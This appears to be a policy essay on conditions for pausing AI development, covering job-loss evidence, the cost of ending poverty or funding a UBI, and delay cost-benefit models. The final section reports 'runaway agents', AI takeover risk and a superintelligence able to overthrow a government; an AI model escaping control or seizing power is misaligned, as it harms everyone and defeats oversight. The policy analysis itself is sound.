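The two tax models were fitted to the decline of routine work in factories and offices. AI also threatens the jobs of programmers, analysts and other professionals, who may find it easier to cope because many of them have savings. Savings matter a lot in Beraja and Zorzi's analysis. When they assumed that people had less readily available money, the gain from slowing automation rose from 0.20% to 0.24%. In the 2022 version, assuming that people had much more reduced the gain substantially. A software engineer with a year's pay in the bank can afford to spend six months retraining, but AI can also do much of the work of customer service agents, who are less likely to have such savings.

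Displaced workers also need other jobs to move into. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, used an AI model to assess about 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations and found that AI could do about a third of them. Those tasks were concentrated in occupations that require similar skills. A market researcher who loses her job to AI would naturally look for work as a data analyst, but AI is probably taking over that job too. However, Fan also finds that mental skills transfer between occupations more easily than manual ones, which should help office workers.

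Fan's simulations suggest that speed can cancel out this advantage. During the gradual automation of recent decades, switching occupations made up for about half of workers' wage losses. If AI spread just as widely by 2030, switching would make up for only about a third. So professionals may cope better than factory workers did with a transition of the same length, but the AI transition might be shorter.

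### How many jobs AI has taken so far

By late 2026, AI had changed hiring in some occupations without clearly changing total employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated October 14. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026), published the same day as the EconoTimes article, says an effect on employment was finally showing up but was smaller than people might expect.

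Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where the authorities record every wage payment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at companies that first used AI in 2023 with each company's earlier trend, using companies that didn't adopt AI as a check. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than at the non-adopters. The whole gap came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at these companies was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change. These companies were too small to affect national employment, and AI adoption explained only about a quarter of the jobs lost in the industries most exposed to it.

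American payroll records show a similar pattern by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from the country's largest payroll software provider and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% in relative terms, after accounting for other changes at their companies. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated in work that AI does by itself rather than work it helps people do. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

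Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in occupations highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared. Hiring in these occupations could still have fallen, since the workers AI makes more productive may be those who already have the jobs.

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon surveyed 1,250 Americans about AI and their work in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or other advancement. The 3% represents fewer than 40 people, and a laid-off worker may not know whether AI was the real reason.

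Still, 3% in about three and a half years is a little under 1% a year. At the start of Levy Yeyati's slow path, about 0.9% of the workforce loses a job to AI each year, compared with about 3.2% at the start of the fast path. If Dixon's respondents were right about why they lost their jobs, the United States was closer to the slow path. That could change quickly, and the comparison depends on Levy Yeyati's assumption that a tenth of the eventual adoption has already happened.

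Dixon's question also leaves out people who were never hired because of AI, and the Danish and American payroll data suggest that they have borne most of the harm. These people get little attention in the models. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, later generations lose slightly when the government slows automation, because lower profits mean lower dividends. Insurance for displaced workers, which has a large effect in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, would pay nothing to a 23-year-old who has never had a job. A UBI would reach that person, though in the same model it would not slow automation.

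## When basic needs would count as met, and who would pay

A pause that lasts "until basic needs are met" could end within a year or last longer than a lifetime, depending on whose needs count and how officials measure them. Supporters might mean that nobody in the world lives on less than $3 a day, that every country has a social protection floor, that one rich country has enacted a UBI, or only that displaced workers get income support. Under any of these definitions, someone must be able to tell when the condition has been met (test 1), and someone must pay to meet it.

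### Nobody below $3 a day

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices so that $3 means what it bought in the United States in 2021. Its *Poverty, Prosperity and Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts about 811 million people, one in ten, below that line. The rate has not changed since 2019.

Waiting alone would not meet this condition. Unless growth per person picks up, the Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than today. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) finds that on current paths the extreme poverty rate would rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, adding more than 600 million people. Over half of the extremely poor now live in countries where poverty has increased in the past ten years, and poor countries' populations are growing five times as fast as those of other countries.

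Even if every country cut poverty as fast as South Korea once did, 1.2% of the world would remain below the extreme poverty line in 2050, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The pause would still be in place after 24 years, because more than 100 million people would still be extremely poor.

Nobody could certify that extreme poverty had reached zero. The United Nations' *No poverty* counts 826 million extremely poor people in 2026, 15 million more than the World Bank does, and projects that the rate will fall to about 9% by 2030. Both counts are estimates, because most countries don't survey their people every year. *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026) reports that the surveys typically reach between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, which is at most 5,000 people in a country of 50 million.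 Even if a survey of that size found nobody below the line, it could have missed about 30,000 extremely poor people by chance. Families also fall below the line after a bad harvest and climb back the next year.

A workable version would therefore have to allow a small rate of unmet need, for example less than 1% for three years in a row. But 1% of the world's population is more than 80 million people, and campaigners who promised to wait for everyone might not accept leaving that many out.

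### Why a cash line leaves needs out

Mahler calls the $3 line "austere". The average extremely poor person consumes about $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Someone who moves from $2.90 to $3.10 a day is no longer counted as extremely poor, though she eats much as she did before. The Bank also reports that 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and that a single shock could push most of them back into poverty.

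A pause that used the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day would treat nearly all Americans as already provided for. Yet an American who lives on $40 a day, more than 13 times that line, may be sleeping in a car. Richer countries generally set their own, higher lines.

Money also can't buy a service that doesn't exist. A mother with $4 a day may live two days' walk from a clinic. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and an Oxford research center try to account for this with an index that goes beyond income. Its indicators include housing, sanitation, electricity, cooking fuel, food and education, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) finds 1.2 billion people in acute poverty across 108 countries, or 18.9% of those countries' population. UNDP's *Global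 Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that 83% of them live in rural areas, where pipes, power lines and clinics are expensive to provide.

This index is closer to what "basic needs" means, and 33 countries have at least halved their poverty rates by this measure in under 15 years. But it would be an awkward trigger for ending a pause. The 2026 edition shows 51.5 million more poor people than the previous one, but The Straits Times reports that only 13 of the 108 countries had new data and that population growth was a major factor. An AI company could have to wait for a statistics office to repeat a survey last done in 2019.

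### A social protection floor in every country

In 2012, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, set out the social protection floor. A country with a floor guarantees essential health care, and a basic income for children, older people, and adults who can't earn enough. A floor is closer to "everyone is secure" than a poverty line is, because it covers people who are getting by now but could lose their jobs or fall ill.

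The United Nations tracks the share of people who have at least one social protection benefit. In 2023 that share passed half for the first time, reaching 52.4%, but 3.8 billion people still had none. Coverage varies greatly by benefit. The last column of the table below is a straight-line projection from the average pace between 2015 and 2023.

| Who is covered | 2023 | Gain since 2015 (percentage points) | Everyone covered at this pace |
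|---|---|---|---|
| Older people with a pension | 79.6% | 5.5 | 2053 |
| People with any benefit at all | 52.4% | 9.6 | 2063 |
| Vulnerable people with tax-funded assistance | 37.3% | 10.6 | 2070 |
| Unemployed people with unemployment benefits | 16.7% | 1.3 | Around 2535 |

The benefit that matters most to people who fear losing their jobs to AI is spreading most slowly. These dates are only a rough guide, since a government can create a pension in a single year and the last countries will probably be the hardest to cover. Receiving one benefit is also far from having all basic needs met. A family that receives a small child allowance counts as covered, even if the parents can't afford a doctor.

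The words "every country" cause the most trouble. Mahler names seven countries that suffer from conflict, poor economic management and high corruption all at once: Afghanistan, Haiti, Mozambique, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. The pause would last until each of them had a working benefits system. Any government that wanted AI stopped for other reasons, perhaps because its own companies were behind, could prolong the pause by not setting one up. Requiring a floor for only nine-tenths of the world's people would remove that veto, but it could leave out a few small, desperate countries.

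### A basic income in one rich country

A UBI law is much easier to verify, because a court can read it and payment records will show whether the money has gone out. No country pays every adult enough to live on. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a plan that would probably have paid 2,500 francs a month. The wait for such a law could therefore end after a single favorable election or last many decades.

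The law would have to specify which country must adopt a universal basic income (UBI) and how much it must pay. Otherwise Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, could end a worldwide pause by itself, or a large country could end it by paying everyone $5 a month. Even a generous UBI in the United States would do nothing for the 811 million people below the World Bank's poverty line.

A later legislature could also cancel the payments after AI development had resumed. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) discusses the worry that people whose labor has lost its value would have little power to defend a UBI. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people who don't work. But they note that other schemes would give the public more control. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state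 a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" gives each citizen shares, which a government would have to confiscate rather than just stop making payments.

They also describe universal basic services, in which the state provides things such as food and housing directly. This comes closest to meeting the needs themselves, but it is harder to verify than a payment because an inspector would have to judge whether apartments were fit to live in, not just count them.

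### Income support for displaced workers only

The narrowest definition covers only people who lose work to AI, and a legislature could meet it within months. In the United States, lawmakers might extend unemployment insurance, which usually replaces less than half of a worker's pay for up to 26 weeks. The pause could end once a law guaranteed, say, 80% of lost wages for two years.

No agency reliably counts people who have lost their jobs to AI, so the law might have to cover everyone who is laid off, whatever the cause, which would cost more. This support would have to be a permanent entitlement, because supporting everyone displaced by the end of 2026 would not help people displaced in 2030.

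### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

Levitt quotes Paul Niehaus, an economist who co-founded the charity GiveDirectly, on the simplest way to think about the cost. A person living on $1.50 a day needs another 65 cents to reach $2.15, the World Bank's poverty line until 2025. Everyone's shortfall added together is the poverty gap, which was about 0.08% of world output in 2023. Ending poverty for that amount would require giving each person exactly what they lack, and no government knows who is living on $1.50.

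In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost for a government that has to guess how poor each household is. They used national surveys that record what a sample of households consumes, along with facts an official could check, such as what the roof is made of. They trained a model on part of each survey to predict the range of living standards among households with the same visible features. They then calculated how much to pay each kind of household to shrink the poverty gap as cheaply as possible. Finally, they tested these payments using survey data from households left out of the training, and raised the budget until only 1% of people remained below the poverty line.

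Suppose 100 families have thatched roofs and no electricity. Some live on $1.20 a day per person and some on $2.50, and an official can't tell which is which. Bringing the poorest up to the $2.15 poverty line means paying all 100 families 95 cents a day per person, including those already above it. This uncertainty raises the cost. In the 23 countries studied, home to half the world's poor, cutting the poverty rate from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year, 5.5 times the reduction in the poverty gap.

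The targeted plan would still cost only 19% as much as a UBI in those countries. A UBI at the poverty line pays everyone $2.15 a day, although seven out of eight people there are not extremely poor. The targeted plan gives nothing to households that are very unlikely to be poor and a small top-up to many of the rest. Targeting saves much less in the poorest countries, where most households need the money.

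When extended to the whole world, the estimate was about $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world output. Levitt compares this with $895 billion for a UBI, but the two figures don't seem to cover the same countries. Since $170 billion is 19% of $895 billion, the UBI figure must be for the 23 countries alone, and a worldwide UBI would cost more.

The 2026 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* covers 34 countries with 76% of the world's poor. It puts the cost in those countries at $211 billion a year, again 19% of the cost of a UBI. It puts the worldwide cost at $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of output. These figures use the old $2.15 line. At the $3 line, the cost in the 34 countries rises by 64%, to $347 billion. If the worldwide figure rose by the same proportion, it would be about $500 billion a year.

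The wording of the end condition affects the cost even more. Sahoo and colleagues find that reaching every poor household would take something close to a UBI, because no model can identify the last few. In the 34 countries, even at the old line, changing the condition from "fewer than 1%" to "nobody" would raise the cost from $211 billion a year to about $1.1 trillion.

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. That is about twice the $304 billion yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty, and also more than the rough figure for the $3 line. However, stopping the construction would not send the money to poor households.

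Most of the money would have to come from abroad. The program would cost 16% of national output in the average country studied, and few poor countries could raise that much in taxes. Rich countries' foreign aid came to 0.21% of world output in 2023, so they would have to more than double it. Instead they have been cutting aid, and the United Nations reports that grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7% in 2024, to $19.1 billion.

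### What $1,000 a month for every American would cost

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) cites an estimate that paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.1 trillion a year. That is about 11% of national output and ten times the worldwide cost of nearly ending extreme poverty, as measured by the old poverty line. The estimate is a gross cost, the total of all the checks. The net cost, which counts only the money that moves from one person to another, would be lower because many recipients would also pay the taxes that fund the checks.

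The five adults below have invented incomes that are about as unequal as American ones. Their checks total $60,000 a year, and a 15% tax on all income pays for them.

| Income | Basic income | Extra tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $1,500 | +$10,500 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $4,500 | +$7,500 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 | +$4,500 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $230,000 | $12,000 | $34,500 | −$22,500 |

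The government sends out $60,000, but only $22,500 moves from one person to another. If the whole country looked like this, the net cost would be 37.5% of $3.1 trillion, or about $1.2 trillion a year, around 4% of output. Replacing existing benefits with the UBI would reduce the new spending further, but could leave some people who depend on those benefits worse off.

Supporters of a UBI prefer the net figure and opponents prefer the gross one, and neither is complete. It makes little sense to count the $12,000 for the person who earns $80,000 as a burden on the country, because she neither gains nor loses. But the tax, whose size depends on the gross cost, takes another 15 cents of every extra dollar that she and everybody else earn, which may lead some of them to work less.

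### Paying for the condition with the thing it stops

Suppose a legislature pauses AI until a UBI exists and plans to fund the UBI from AI companies' profits. The pause holds back those profits, so the UBI never starts and the pause never ends. This pause fails test 2 (pausing must not prevent the condition from coming true). The objection matters because several well-known plans, including BIEN's public fund and Sanders' stock tax, depend on AI's gains.

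Nayebi asks how capable AI would have to be before its profits could pay for a UBI without new taxes. The basic requirement is

B/Y ≤ Θ × (1 − c) × R

B/Y is the cost of the UBI as a share of national output. R is the share of national output that goes to the owners of the machines and software doing automated work. Θ is the share of that income that the public receives through taxes or ownership, and c is the fraction that running costs take. As AI gets more capable, R rises, and more money is available to share.

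To be cautious, Nayebi assumes that no new jobs appear and that the share of tasks machines can do stays at 42%. The UBI costs 11% of output, and the public receives 14.5% of the income, roughly the effective federal tax rate on American corporations. A plausible value for running costs is 60%. Nayebi concludes that to fund the UBI, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as the automation that came before it. If AI added nothing in 2025 and then doubled in capability every year, it would reach that level around 2028, or around 2052 if each doubling took ten years.

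At today's tax rate, no AI could pay for this UBI, however capable it was, although this account implies that a pause in 2026 would stop AI just short of doing so. The public would receive 14.5% of the 40% left after running costs, or 5.8 cents of each dollar. For the public to collect 11% of national output at that rate, the owners of automation would have to earn 190% of national output, and they can't earn more than all of it. With Nayebi's settings, their earnings reach 100% of national output when AI is about 3.6 times as productive as earlier automation, well before the supposed threshold.

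The model is more useful on tax rates. Nayebi finds that raising the public's share to a third would halve the threshold, to about three. The government would then receive 13.3 cents of each dollar, and the owners of automation would have to earn about 83% of national output. That is possible in theory, but it leaves less than a fifth of output for everyone's wages. Lower running costs would help, as would less competition among AI companies, which would keep their profits high. A legislature could raise the public's share during a pause, without better AI.

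The circularity objection also depends on governments getting the money if AI development continued. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so when automation shifts income from workers to owners, public budgets can tighten even if the economy grows. In the paper's main scenario, further automation of public services has this effect in all but two members of the European Union. The effect is worse if foreign investors own the new machines, because much of their income isn't taxed locally. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably add to the pressure on budgets.

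Foreign ownership is a problem for any country whose AI comes from American or Chinese companies. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the main question about taxing AI is which tax can reach profits when the owners are abroad. Denmark could tax Danish companies' use of AI, but Danish voters would depend on American law to get a share of OpenAI's profits. Critics of a tax on AI use warn that it could push customers toward foreign models.

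AI companies could still profit during a pause on frontier development by selling the models they already had. Their profits might even rise for a while, because they would spend less on training new ones. A moratorium on data centers would hurt profits more, because it would limit how many customers the existing models could serve.

### Where the objection bites

For extreme poverty, the best reply is that the money already exists. Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*, write that the financing "is not a moonshot" and that the world has chosen not to provide it. Sahoo and colleagues see "no question" that wealthy countries could afford it. They report an early 2026 survey in which 73.5% of people in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5% of national output to governments in poor countries, although answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying.

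These sources are not independent. Faye runs GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, and Joshua Blumenstock worked on both the cost estimate and the call for action. But even if the true cost were double the estimate, it would be about 0.6% of world output, which rich countries could pay without any new technology.

Kharas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested cash transfers on this scale. Small programs have raised consumption and school enrollment without discouraging work on average. In Kenya, payments worth about 15% of the local economy hardly raised prices. Payments across a whole country might have different effects, especially if large inflows of dollars pushed up its exchange rate. Kharas and colleagues propose a trial in one country, funded by donors at about $1 billion a year for five years. They also accept that cash does "not build roads, staff clinics, or train teachers",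 so the UNDP's index would improve more slowly than the income figures.

The objection therefore has little force against the $3 line. Governments could pay now but have decided not to, and they would be just as unwilling if AI companies were twice as rich. That makes the condition coherent on this point, but it also makes the pause look less necessary.

A social protection floor is harder to afford. In 2024, the ILO estimated that low- and middle-income countries would need about $1.4 trillion more each year, over half of it for health care. That is several times what rich countries give in aid, so even with their help, much of the money would have to come from growth in the poorer countries. If AI sped up that growth, a long pause would delay the floor. The objection has some force here, but it depends on a benefit from AI that poverty figures do not yet show.

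Whether the United States could fund a UBI during a pause depends on the amount. At $1,000 a month, it could pay through ordinary taxes. It collects about 25% of national output in taxes, while Denmark collects more than 40%, so it has room for a program with a net cost of around 4% of output. The objection that a pause would remove the funding applies only if Congress insists on using AI's profits.

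A UBI meant to replace wages altogether, at $4,000 a month, would take about 42% of output, and no country could pay that while also funding schools, hospitals and pensions at today's level. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) accepts that some form of UBI may become necessary if machines take over nearly all work, and suggests considering payments that rise with total output. A UBI that replaced wages would need the output of a highly automated economy, so a pause that waited for it would never end. Most people would also still earn wages during the pause, so they would not need it yet.

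By contrast, the cost of supporting displaced workers rises and falls with the number of layoffs. If 1% of a workforce of 170 million lost their jobs each year and received $30,000 a year for two years, the program would cost about $100 billion a year. The program would not need money from AI at that level. But if losses stayed for two years at the 8.75% peak in Levy Yeyati's fast scenario, the cost would reach about $890 billion a year.

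A legislature could pass the program during a pause, when it looked cheap, and find it underfunded once development resumed. A tax on automated jobs, like the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, would reduce that risk because it would bring in more money as layoffs rose.

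## What a delay costs and what it buys

Critics of a pause count what the world goes without, and supporters count the danger it avoids. A simple rule puts the two on one scale. A pause of T years pays when

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (what is at stake) > T × (benefit forgone each year)

Comparing the harms and benefits of a delay requires a common unit, and lives are the easiest to use. Suppose a two-year pause would lower the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so that reduction would save 82 million lives on average. Suppose also that the delayed AI would have saved 5 million lives a year, about one in twelve of the people who now die each year. The pause would then lose 10 million lives and save about eight times as many.

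These inputs are invented, apart from the population, and changing any one of them can reverse the answer.

| What changes | Lives the pause saves on average | Lives it costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 million | 10 million | Yes |
| The risk falls by only 0.1 points | 8.2 million | 10 million | No |
| The same one-point fall takes 20 years | 82 million | 100 million | No |
| AI would have prevented every death | 82 million | 124 million | No |
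| The catastrophe would kill 100 million people | 1 million | 10 million | No |
| The pause raises the risk by one point | −82 million | 10 million | No |

The benefit lost by delaying AI is limited, at least when measured in lives, because AI can't save more people than die. How much a pause would reduce risk is much less certain. Some informed people think it would remove most of the danger and others think it would add to it, so the result usually depends on this estimate. The number of lives at stake matters almost as much. Anyone who also counts the people who would be born over the next thousand years will accept a long delay for a very small reduction in risk.

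### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are alive now, although he is known for work on human extinction that gives great weight to future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first.

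The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years, since very few 20-year-olds die in any given year. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

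This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. On that assumption, it is best to launch once another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting.

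| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

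If research reduces the risk quickly, only a short wait is needed, and if research achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths. The best wait also changes somewhat with other assumptions. With a starting risk of 20% and a yearly reduction of 10%, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before it. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch now.

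One simplification in Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, the model assumes that 1 person in 40 dies every year from the start. The real figure is about 1 in 130, because most people alive are far from old age. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years.

A later version of the model separates the time before anyone has built a dangerous system from the time after. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built such a system, before wide release, because researchers can then test the real thing and use it to help with their work. In most of the model's scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point without delay and then pause for a few months to a few years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a halt to frontier training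 today would come too early.

Bostrom also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance. This supports conditional pauses in general, as long as the condition provides evidence about the danger.

### Whose lives and whose consent

Haggstrom, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work, objects in the reply *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation ignores what people want. Haggstrom thinks that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked how much risk of dying in 2030 they would take for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they also care about what happens to humanity after they die. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist" and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds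 superintelligence. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence similarly demands public buy-in.

A critic commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that its ethical assumption settles the answer in advance, because if only living people matter and only AI can keep them alive, of course they should gamble. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, so the assumption describes real policy better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live does. He added that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and the paper doesn't recommend a policy.

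The critic has the stronger argument on one point. Governments may care less about future people, but few politicians would be indifferent to human extinction even if everyone now alive got a long and happy life first. Even someone who values humanity's survival only as much as the lives of all living people would double the stake in the break-even rule, and so would accept the same pause for half the reduction in risk.

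### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs AI's economic gains against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI, then stops and keeps the gains.

The best time to stop depends on how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of everything at risk, so society should stop when

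v = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Jones sets v at about 6 for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because a second car adds less to a life than the first did, while being alive to enjoy both cars is worth more.

The time v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), v reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Markus' Academy (2025), a summary of a lecture by Jones, also treats the log case as central. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), v reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, and society should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

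The technology is identical in the two cases, so a disagreement about whether to race ahead may be about how much good another million dollars does for someone who already has one. The yearly risk matters too. If it is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already 6, society should never start.

Jones also considers the case where AI reduces ordinary deaths, which makes a much larger risk acceptable. Extra years of life stay valuable to people even when they are so rich that extra money has lost most of its value. For a rich country, then, possible cures are a better reason to hurry than greater wealth.

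The original model has no option to wait while AI gets safer. Houlden (2024) added one in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, but later found an error in the code, which had returned a locally good answer rather than the best one overall. The corrected version, posted in August 2025, finds that some pause is best in cases where Houlden's first version had found it best not to pause.

Society can also spend money to reduce the danger. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list a follow-up paper on how much it should spend. The paper's benchmark is the Covid pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

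### What the poor would miss

People without a doctor or a good school have the most to gain from AI that can treat or teach them. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people do, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and many of them can't wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore accept a shorter delay. Jones' model supports the same conclusion, since an extra dollar is worth much more to someone who lives on $3 a day.

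AI already helps in some poor places. In a randomized trial in Sierra Leone, students used a tutor based on Google's Gemini in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But the tutor helped the stronger students most and those furthest behind least.

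*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study OpenAI helped run, covered about 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions with an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their patients did not report clearly better recoveries.

Both programs used existing models, so a pause on frontier development would not stop a ministry from putting the same tutor in every school in Sierra Leone. The obstacles there are mostly shortages of electricity, devices and teachers' time. The loss from a pause would be the improvements that later models would have brought.

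That difference could still be large. A better tutor may matter less than a new malaria drug that only a future model could discover. Most of the loss would also come after the pause ended. If a two-year pause moved the drug from 2032 to 2034, people who caught malaria in those two years would go without it, even if AI development had resumed long before. So the benefit in the break-even rule has to be what better models would eventually add each year, which may be far more than they would have added during the pause.

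Even so, poor people would get these benefits only if somebody made them available. Effective malaria treatments already exist, and people still die because they don't get them. Bostrom leaves aside the question of who would receive the benefits of superintelligence, but the case from the standpoint of the poor depends on the answer.

A moratorium on data centers is worse for poor users than a pause on training, because it makes computing power scarce, and a bank in London can outbid a school in Freetown for it.

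### The industry's objections

The AI and data center industries have an interest in making a moratorium look expensive. Their main domestic claim is about jobs. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), which the industry's trade group commissioned, credits data centers with about 4.7 million American jobs in 2023. Only about 600,000 of these are in the industry itself. The rest are at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where industry and supplier employees spend their pay.

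The 4.7 million is a poor measure of how many people would lose work under a moratorium. It includes people who work at existing data centers, which would stay open under the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It also includes everyone else the industry supports, although many electricians and cooks would find other customers. The people who build data centers and make the equipment inside them are most clearly at risk. Losing a large project would also hurt a town that depends on it.

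AI companies make a broader claim about lost benefits. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also warns that if companies like his don't build advanced AI, authoritarian governments may control it. He profits from AI, and nobody can check his forecast yet. But the same essay calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up, which does not obviously serve his company.

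### "Pause to do what?"

When Sanders demanded an immediate pause in September 2026, he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of OpenAI's runaway agents. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel objected, asking "Pause to do what?" and saying that pausing right now would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. He would want to make sure that the systems about to start the process were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors". He worries that a pause now could use up the world's patience before then. Companies would also keep adding computing power during the pause unless a moratorium on data centers stopped them, and when the pause ended they could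 train much more capable models all at once. Bostrom lists this sudden jump in capability among the ways a pause could backfire, along with the chance that an early pause would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again.

Two months later, Paul Christiano gave a specific answer to Patel's question on Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He thinks the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and slowing down would then be too dangerous for the labs even if they saw their models going wrong. If nobody slows down, he sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government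 will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if development continues at full speed, and wants the pause to last until alignment is ready as well as security.

Improving security is a good use of a pause because it doesn't require a more capable model, and outsiders could test the result by trying to break in. Alignment research is a less certain use. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution. If that takes systems more capable than today's, a pause could delay the solution too.

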